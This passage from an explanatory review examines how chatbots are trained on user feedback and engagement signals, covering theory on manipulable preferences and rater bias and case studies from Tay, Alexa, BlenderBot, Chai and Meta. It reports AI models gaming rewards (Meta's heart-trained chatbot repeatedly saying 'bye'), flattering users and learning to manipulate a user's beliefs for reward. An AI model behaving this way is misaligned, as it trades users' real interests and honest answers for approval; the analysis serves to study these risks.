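| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

In an A/B test of the first four rows, each successive row would beat the one before. Engagement doubles while the benefit disappears, and then the user suddenly leaves. But better content also lengthens sessions, by raising $q$, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which has happened. The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it still mistakes longer sessions for greater benefit.

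Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available. When the content that maximises engagement is not the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content, or less valuable and slower to satisfy the user. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

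The second case probably fits chatbots better. A chatbot user normally has to type something to continue, whereas a feed can play the next video automatically, so the impulse to continue may be weaker with a chatbot. But a chatbot that takes six messages to fix a spreadsheet formula produces more engagement than one that fixes it in one. The impulsive case seems more plausible for companionship or role-play.

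The model also assumes that users judge accurately, before opening the app, whether a session will be worth it. If they are too optimistic, they may keep coming back after sessions stop being worth it, and a company that watches for people leaving will notice the problem late.

### Preferences that the chatbot changes

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the person rates the system's actions, and those actions can change that state.

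In one example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. It doesn't need to have the aim of changing him, because his changed ratings are the best source of reward. Training experiments with simulated users have since produced manipulative behaviour in language models.

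Planning only one step ahead would avoid harming Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which wins a click now and makes the reader trust the system less later. A longer planning horizon would take that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence people, because a longer one discourages some harms but rewards others.

They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Rating everything by the person's final preferences allows the system to manipulate those preferences, and they consider standard RLHF similar, since people judge answers after reading them. Using only the person's initial preferences can lock the person into them. If Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, starts out approving of his own unhealthy thoughts, a system trained on his initial preferences will encourage those thoughts even if he would later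 have questioned them. The most cautious objective allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

These are toy examples whose results depend on the numbers chosen for them. They prove that an incentive to change users can exist, but its strength depends on how much a chatbot actually changes people. Ordinary RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it gives a model little reason to plan to change a user over several weeks. An A/B test could still favour a model that happened to change its users in ways that made them return more often, even if the model did no planning.

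### Who rates, and when

All of this assumes that the developer knows what users think, but the few who rate answers may differ from the rest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) models the case in which dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones, all accurately. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down and concludes that half the answers are bad, when only 20% are.

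The paper's correction estimates quality separately for each topic, then weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings. This fixes the problem if, for instance, programmers rate more often than people asking for recipes and also get worse answers. But it assumes that within a topic, whether a user rates an answer doesn't depend on its quality. If all 10,000 answers were about cooking, the corrected estimate would still be 50%.

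Error in user ratings may do little harm when a developer compares two models, as long as it affects both equally. It is more serious when users with different tastes differ in how often they rate. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 users prefer frank answers and 4,000 prefer flattery. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second rate, the developer gets 60 votes for frankness and 120 for flattery. With a hundred times as many users, the votes would still favor flattery two to one, even though most users prefer frankness.

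Timing causes a similar bias. People rate a cover letter before any employer has read it, so the rating can reflect how impressive it sounds but not whether it got them an interview. Agreement between raters does not rule out bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared conditions can push many raters in the same direction, and checks that look for disagreement will then miss the bias.

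### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to combine several rewards, as commercial developers already do. In the business-plan example, a third reward with a weight of 1 that favoured the frank answer by 1 point would reduce flattery from 23% to about 4%, but that reward would have to detect the flattery. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models of the same kind. This helps with errors that differ between the models, but models trained on the same biased ratings would probably share the bias.

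When a reward is a weighted sum of approval and honesty, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh a loss of honesty. Constraints prevent this by setting limits that approval can't override. The method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one main objective while requiring minimum scores on the others. A developer could use user approval to choose only among policies that meet a standard of accuracy, even if less accurate ones were more popular. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a different approach, by Moskovitz and colleagues, that raises a reward only to the point where over-optimisation begins. To find that point, the developer needs to compare the reward with a more trustworthy measure.

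Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the business-plan example, this penalty is 0.5 points, equal to the net gap. It returns flattery to the starting model's rate of 10%. A developer who wanted the 1.5% rate achieved under the primary reward would need a larger penalty. Either penalty requires software that can detect when an answer endorses a false belief, and training may lead the model to flattering answers that the software misses.

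Better measures would address the problem closer to its source. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied, even if there are too few responses to train on directly. *RLHS* (2025) has raters judge advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, while satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on a believable simulation, which is easier to produce for a choice between two products than for advice about a marriage.

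Companies may also have little reason to adopt any of this. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, concedes that customers may prefer products that please them in the moment. It suggests that the downsides of such products could eventually create pressure for change, but the same customers have kept using engagement-driven media despite its known downsides.

### The paternalism objection

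A developer that discounts users' approval must rely on some other judgement instead. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that helps people flourish, asks who has the standing to define flourishing and when a system may resist what a user says they want. If a grieving person asks for comfort and no advice, a company that trains its chatbot to give advice anyway because it is "better for them" is overruling an adult's decision about their own life.

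*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the people who set an AI's built-in rules can in principle coerce users who don't endorse those rules, but that whether they actually do depends on background conditions. The charge of coercion would presumably be much weaker if users could easily switch to another chatbot.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots should act as fiduciaries, advisers with a duty to put the client's interests first. Under this proposal, a chatbot may sometimes depart from the client's expressed wishes, but it should guide clients and leave decisions to them. Telling someone that their business plan has a flaw fits that role, since they can still go ahead with the plan.

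The objection is strongest when a developer overrides an explicit request. It is weaker when the developer gives thumbs-up ratings less weight, because a user who gives a thumbs-up isn't asking the developer to train future models to flatter. A user may request blunt criticism and then rate praise highly, and following the ratings would then override what the user asked for.

A user's explicit requests can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Obeying the later request defeats the purpose of the first, while refusing it puts her earlier wishes above her current ones. The developer has to choose a default, and Alice's rating after the meal wouldn't show which default was right.

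## First trials with public chatbots, 2016 to 2023

The earliest public trials came before most of this theory. The chatbots were weak by today's standards, but their developers published details that companies now rarely disclose. Meta and Chai Research also released data from users' conversations.

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Within 24 hours users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of these posts required no learning, because anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" could make Tay post their words, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). But Tay also began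 generating offensive messages of its own, eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports. Later developers added filters and a delay before models learned from what users typed.

### Alexa's corrections

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had a narrower problem that was easier to solve with users' help. When Alexa transcribes "play Imagine Dragons" as "play maj and dragons" and can't find the band, some customers give up and others repeat the request more clearly. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) used corrections from customers who repeated their requests to help those who would have given up.

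Researchers took three months of anonymised Alexa logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. Alexa's language software reduced each request to an interpretation, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request counted together. Each session became a path from one interpretation to the next, ending in failure if the customer cut Alexa off or gave up after an error, and in success otherwise.

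For an original request $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, the system calculates

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\sum_{n \ge 0} P_n(t \mid s)$$

where $P_n(t \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$ in exactly $n$ steps. It picks the request with the highest score, which may be the original. Suppose that "play maj and dragons" never works, but 40% of the people who say it go on to say "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time. The replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the original scores 0, so Alexa makes the substitution for everyone, without asking.

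Alexa's underlying models stayed the same. Amazon put the rewrites in a lookup table that it updated daily, and a separate check blocked any that did significantly worse than the original request. In an A/B test lasting over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly helped outnumbered those that significantly hurt by 11.8 to 1. Ponnusamy and colleagues don't report the failure rate, so it is unclear how many failures the rewrites prevented.

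Some of the bad rewrites came from customers who had asked for a substitute, which looks the same in the logs as correcting a mistake. For example, the system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such requests had often failed during part of the three months, so customers had asked for something similar instead.

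The system also affected its own future data, because once Alexa rewrote a request, the customer reacted to the rewrite. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), Amazon's researchers reported that ignoring this increased errors over time, and that a version that tracked how well each rewrite performed reduced defects by up to 31%. Any chatbot that learns from reactions to its own answers has a similar problem.

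Rephrasing is still a useful sign that a user is dissatisfied, but chatbot developers can rarely apply one user's correction to other users' requests. After receiving a condolence letter, one person may ask for a warmer version and another for a shorter one, and neither change would suit everyone who asks for such a letter.

### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot, built at Facebook, that collected training data by making small talk. After each message from the user, a classifier estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the system saved the message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. Otherwise the chatbot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system saved the user's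 answer as feedback. The developers then retrained the chatbot on both kinds of example.

The classifier needed only 1,000 training examples to detect dissatisfaction much better than a method based on the chatbot's uncertainty about what to say. This makes sense, because a mistake is easier to recognise after the user has written "What are you talking about?" than before.

Hancock and colleagues tested whether the chatbot could pick which of 20 candidate lines a person had said next. A version trained on 20,000 examples of human small talk got 30.3% right. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users and 60,000 pieces of feedback raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples to start from, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Training the chatbot on its own replies,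 even those the classifier had approved, reduced accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

Despite the paper's title, the "users" were paid crowdworkers. People paid to chat will usually answer when asked what the chatbot should have said, but someone who wants a train time may just leave. The test also measured how well the chatbot predicted human small talk, not whether people liked talking to it.

Training a chatbot to imitate users makes sense only when both sides of a conversation are doing the same thing. An assistant trained this way might respond to a request for a recipe by asking for a recipe. Imitating users was therefore of little use for later assistants, but developers continued to look for dissatisfaction in users' wording and to collect new feedback on each model's mistakes.

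### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

In August 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, put a much larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022). A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologised. Users agreed to let Meta release selected conversations for research, but could untick a box to keep a conversation private. Shuster and colleagues planned to filter out bad data and then retrain the model in large batches.

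Meta's researchers expected some users to be hostile, and cited Tay as a precedent. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), they simulated a mix of "helpers", who labelled messages honestly as safe or unsafe, and "trolls", who gave false labels. The error rate of a classifier rose from 4% when it was trained only on helpers' data to 31% when half the contributors were trolls.

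One defence was to train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and discard labels that disagreed with the predictions. This reduced the error rate to 19%. Anyone can mislabel a message by accident, but someone whose labels are repeatedly wrong is probably a troll. Checking each user's record as well as each label reduced the error rate to 12%, fairly close to the 8% that perfect troll removal would have achieved. However, an expert who regularly spots errors other people miss would also disagree with the predictions, and might be removed as a troll.

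Real users were less hostile than the simulated ones. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first few months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this admittedly arbitrary standard, but even in those, much of the feedback seemed genuine.

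Honest ratings were also hard to interpret. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of the chatbot's messages. This was more than 20 times the rate at which people later gave hearts on Meta's commercial chatbot, perhaps because a banner on the website told the earlier users that feedback could improve the system. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked messages to be good, but they said the same of 83% of the messages with no rating and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. Some users may have clicked carelessly, but a crowdworker could also miss why an answer made no sense to the person who received it.

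Xu and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on messages where three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained on about 94,000 user ratings reached 80.7% accuracy, or 82.0% after they removed unreliable users. One trained on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworker ratings, since crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers.

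The reward model was most useful for labelling the many messages nobody had rated. In experiments with a smaller chatbot, training on everything users had typed reduced the share of answers that scored as good from 83% to 79%. Training directly on users' ratings raised it to 85%, and using a reward model built from those ratings to label every answer raised it to nearly 90%. A reward model also scored the answers, so some of the gain may come from learning its quirks.

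Meta then trained a full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, using a method that made good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its answers good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In a live trial of 957 conversations, the new model had a higher thumbs-up rate than the old one (3.47% against 2.12%) and a lower thumbs-down rate (1.40% against 1.63%). But the training also used crowdworkers' ratings, existing safety data and rules for spotting low-quality text, so the improvement can't be credited to users' feedback alone.

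The smaller chatbot needed separate training to answer safely. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of its answers that were safe fell from 64% to 60% after it trained on the reward model's labels. Teaching it to decline sensitive subjects raised the share to over 99%, but it then declined too often until the researchers added examples of when not to decline. When Meta later trained on users' heart reactions, it also used a separate reward model for safety.

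### Which reactions to reward

Thumbs ratings are scarce, but almost every message in the BlenderBot data had some kind of follow-up. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals using 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages and as many from users. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's next reaction, such as whether the user would reply or write at least 20 words. They then used the classifier to choose among 20 possible answers, a method called rejection sampling.

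Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answer won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged how many answers were controversial or unfriendly.

| Reaction the classifier predicts | Lead over original (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
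| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral reply of at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing answers to get any reply produced the most controversy and did not improve quality. People reply to insults and provocations as well as to interesting remarks, so this signal rewards both. Choosing answers that would get a joyful reply halved the rate of controversial messages and improved quality. Most of the signals also made the chatbot ask more questions, which is an easy way to get another message.

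Some of these differences are small. An unfriendliness rate of 12.5% means 25 answers out of 200, compared with 18 for the original chatbot, and chance could easily produce that gap. Pang and colleagues also collected a second hundred comparisons only for signals that looked promising after the first hundred, which probably inflates the reported leads. The gap in controversial answers is much larger, with 49 for "any reply" and 17 for "joyful reply".

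A chatbot that aims for joy could have its own problems. Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversy may discourage people from discussing injustice or a bad day. They didn't test any of the new versions on live users, so they couldn't see whether people would stay longer or come back.

### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai Research runs an app with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) treats engagement as the most important quality of such a chatbot and describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to increase it.

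The labels came from three kinds of user behaviour. An answer could count as good if the user continued the conversation, didn't press the button for a different answer, or gave it enough stars. The app requested ratings for only 5% of answers, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so there was little to learn from a top score. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict three stars or more increased it by about 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad answers mattered more than finding perfect ones.

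The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Without changing the chatbot's weights further, Chai used rejection sampling, in which the chatbot generated four answers to each message and a much smaller reward model selected one.

In the main experiment, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models for 30 days and reported each group's retention relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model. They say each group had at least 10,000 new users.

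| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations increased retention the least. The second model, which predicted whether users would ask for another answer, barely lengthened conversations but increased retention twice as much. A company that wanted users to return would therefore have picked the wrong model if it had tested only conversation length. The third model's advantage over the second, from combining both signals, is less certain because the margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points.

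These are relative increases. If 10% of users had stayed when the chatbot had no reward model, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. Chai didn't publish the actual rate.

In Chai's shorter tests, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, up to a gain of around 50% with 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. More data was still helping at the largest size tested, but Chai measured engagement and never checked the results against an independent judgement of quality.

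Parts of the paper are unfinished, with some results still marked "X%". The abstract reports increases in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest in the main text is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Conversation length also depends on more than the answers, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3% and a two-second delay by 6%.

Later products used most of this approach, and Meta applied it with far more traffic. Chai planned to extend it by repeatedly retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations.

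### Coming back and being better off

Because Chai assigned users to groups at random, its results are good evidence that the reward models caused more people to return. It is less clear whether those people benefited. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If Chai's users had behaved that way, higher retention would suggest that the chatbot had become more worthwhile for at least some of them. But someone who opens a companion app out of habit may not be making a reflective decision.

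The length measure also leaves out the people for whom this question matters most. Irvine and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 100 messages because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, over 6,000 of about 531,000 conversations (1.2%) had more than 500 messages, and some had more than 5,000. Researchers can't tell from a message count whether a person who exchanges thousands of messages with a fictional friend is enjoying a hobby or avoiding everyone they know.

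Alexa's engineers had an easier task than Chai's, because a customer who asks for a song has stated a goal. Even so, they couldn't always tell from their data whether a customer had got the right album or settled for another one. Users of a companion chatbot often state no goal. Chai's published experiments compare only what users did on the app. Chai could have learned more by asking a random sample from each group, including people who had left, how they felt about the time they had spent on the app and what they would otherwise have done with it.

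## Meta's experiments on live users, 2024 to 2025

Two research teams at Meta, which has far more users than Chai, have published the most detailed public accounts of training chatbots on live users' behaviour. One team trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more heart reactions. The other spent over a year making Meta's AI characters more engaging. It tried rewards built from users' reactions, found them too easy to exploit, and relied mainly on paid annotators instead.

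### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes". To check the link to satisfaction, they examined how new Meta AI users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for other differences between users, including how many prompts they sent and how often they asked for images.

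When a user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher with the same increase in thumbs-up, and 7% lower with the same increase in thumbs-down. The number of users who stay changes by less than these percentages. For example, if 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds mean that 21.3% stay.

Ten percentage points is also a very large increase for a reaction that about one message in a thousand receives. Meta's largest later increase in hearts was 0.028 percentage points, from which the regression would predict almost no change in how many people stay. The correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps users, because people who enjoy a chatbot will tend both to send hearts and to come back. Meta could presumably have checked this by comparing retention between the groups in its A/B test, but Han and colleagues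 reported only the hearts.

### A reward model built from a million messages

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. It learned from a million examples to predict whether a chatbot's answer got a heart, based on the answer, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of conversation. Han and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.10) with the length of the answer, so it did little to reward longer answers.

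The model would probably score below 85% at choosing between two answers to the same prompt, because the messages in this test came from different conversations.

Han and colleagues ran a side experiment on this problem with a public dataset of paired answers from Anthropic. They randomly deleted one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest, each labelled good or bad. It was 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on complete pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is reassuring about the training method, but the experiment left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that prompts can predict the labels. Because the deletion was random, the prompts gave no clue to the labels, whereas in Meta's data a prompt like "thanks, goodnight!" strongly predicts that the user will react with a heart.

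A comparison with ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot gives better evidence that the reward model was useful. For each version, Han and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts in a past A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would let Meta reject many poor candidates before any user saw them. Han and colleagues found that the method also worked for several other signals, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict.

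None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Gao and colleagues' results on over-optimisation suggest that the correlation could weaken once a chatbot is trained to raise the score.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Users gave some of the hearts in the training data to factual answers they seemed to think were correct, but the model learned little from them. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style. A wrong answer about a drug dose could score as well as a correct one if both were cheerful, so other rewards were needed for accuracy.

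### Three versions of the chatbot

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from expert annotators' comparisons. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the answer that the relevant reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. A run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, a modest amount of computing for a company of Meta's size.

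| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts from live users, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
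| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing any answer. If Meta left the scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

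Helpfulness fell even though answers that scored well for hearts generally also scored well for helpfulness. The researchers attribute this to a limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, so that moving it towards hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness.

Safety conflicts with hearts more directly, since the safety and heart scores were negatively correlated. The rate of safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction overstates the result when it says the training maintained helpfulness and safety, though the safety reward may well have prevented a larger increase in violations.

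### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more, or about 97 extra hearts per million prompts (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%), and the aggressive version received 28% more, or about 280 extra (18.7% to 37.4%).

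Those intervals are too narrow. Meta randomised users, but its statistics treat every prompt as independent. One enthusiastic user might send fifty prompts and put a heart on ten of the answers, and those ten hearts tell Meta less than ten hearts from ten people. If each user sends $m$ prompts, and the reactions of any one user have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the result is larger by a factor of

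$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance is 18% larger, which is enough to make the moderate version's gain statistically insignificant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

The experiment gives strong evidence that training on hearts can lead to more hearts, but the evidence is weaker for the moderate version, which Han and colleagues say strikes a healthy balance.

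The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. In one example, when a user thanks the chatbot, the baseline wishes them a wonderful rest of the day, while the heart-trained version wishes them a blessed day full of "joy, love, and positivity" and tells them to keep smiling.

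### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

People often end a conversation with a heart, so messages containing "bye" in Meta's training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version therefore learned to say "bye" about four times as often as the baseline. When users typed gibberish or just "ok", it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, the moderate version answers a user's greeting by saying how nice it was to chat, a kind of reply the researchers call "reward-hacky". The reward hacking seems to have grown gradually with the weight on hearts, so a developer who looked only for extreme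 cases would have missed the milder signs in the moderate version.

However, goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. About 2% more of the aggressive version's answers contained "bye", and if each of those was twice as likely to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the change in tone.

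The side effects of a reward depend on when users give it. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot answers that were likely to get a reply, the chatbot asked more questions. Training Meta AI on heart reactions instead made it ask fewer questions and bring conversations to a close.

Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not in reply to gibberish. They didn't test this, and instead limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. They had no systematic way to look for other shortcuts, so they relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't scale and can miss subtle changes.

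### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project on the characters in Meta's AI Studio. People on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create these characters, giving each a name, personality traits and instructions, and share them for others to talk to. The team started from Llama 3.1 and built 15 versions of the language model behind the characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

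The team wanted to increase engagement but couldn't train a model directly on an engagement figure, because an A/B test gives one result for a whole model after a week and doesn't show which of its millions of answers to change. The team therefore trained reward models as stand-ins for engagement, used them to improve the chatbot a little, released it, measured engagement, and repeated the process with new conversations.

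At the start of each round, software filtered out unsafe or identifying material, dropped near-duplicate prompts and balanced what remained. At least 10% of the sample had to be first turns, because first impressions matter, and no single character could account for more than 3%.

Annotators then compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. Some worked from logged conversations, and others chatted with the characters directly. The team removed pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers by those features alone.

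In the first stage of training, candidate models generated several answers to each of a set of recent user prompts, and the team kept the best answer if its score passed a threshold. The chatbot learned to imitate these answers, along with data for safety, image generation and general skills. A short round of training on preference pairs then fixed urgent safety and style problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with the annotators' preferences as the main reward.

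The team also separately tested whether characters stayed in character. Annotators mildly provoked them and marked any answer that broke the character's instructions. The rate of violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The model could hardly have learned this so precisely from hearts or message counts, because users who lose interest when a character breaks its role rarely explain why.

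### Breadth, depth and the results

For each new version, about 10% of traffic went to the new model and 10% to the existing one for a week. Nie and colleagues compared the two groups on two measures:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{periods in which user } i \text{ was active}}{\text{all periods in the test}}$$

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total activity of all users}}{\text{number of users with any activity}}$$

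The periods appear to be days, and the activity appears to be messages sent. Someone who uses a character on two days out of seven contributes 2/7 to breadth, however much they write. Depth measures how active people are if they use the characters at all.

Depth can mislead, because the model affects who counts as active. Suppose 100 people in the control group send 20 messages each. In the group with the new model, 100 people also send 20 messages each, and the model attracts ten more people who send two each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.4, although nobody has lost interest. A model that drives casual users away can also raise depth. Breadth includes inactive users, so it doesn't have this problem.

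The table gives the results for the eight public versions. "n.s." marks a result whose 95% interval includes zero. The win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's answer above the old one's, on conversations from Meta's internal testers and from the public.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
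| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.1% (n.s.) | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. That doesn't quite match their figures, since version 8's breadth was slightly lower than its predecessor's. Seven versions did improve depth, and four (10, 11, 13 and 14) had significant gains on both measures. This is still a good record, especially as the tests were randomised.

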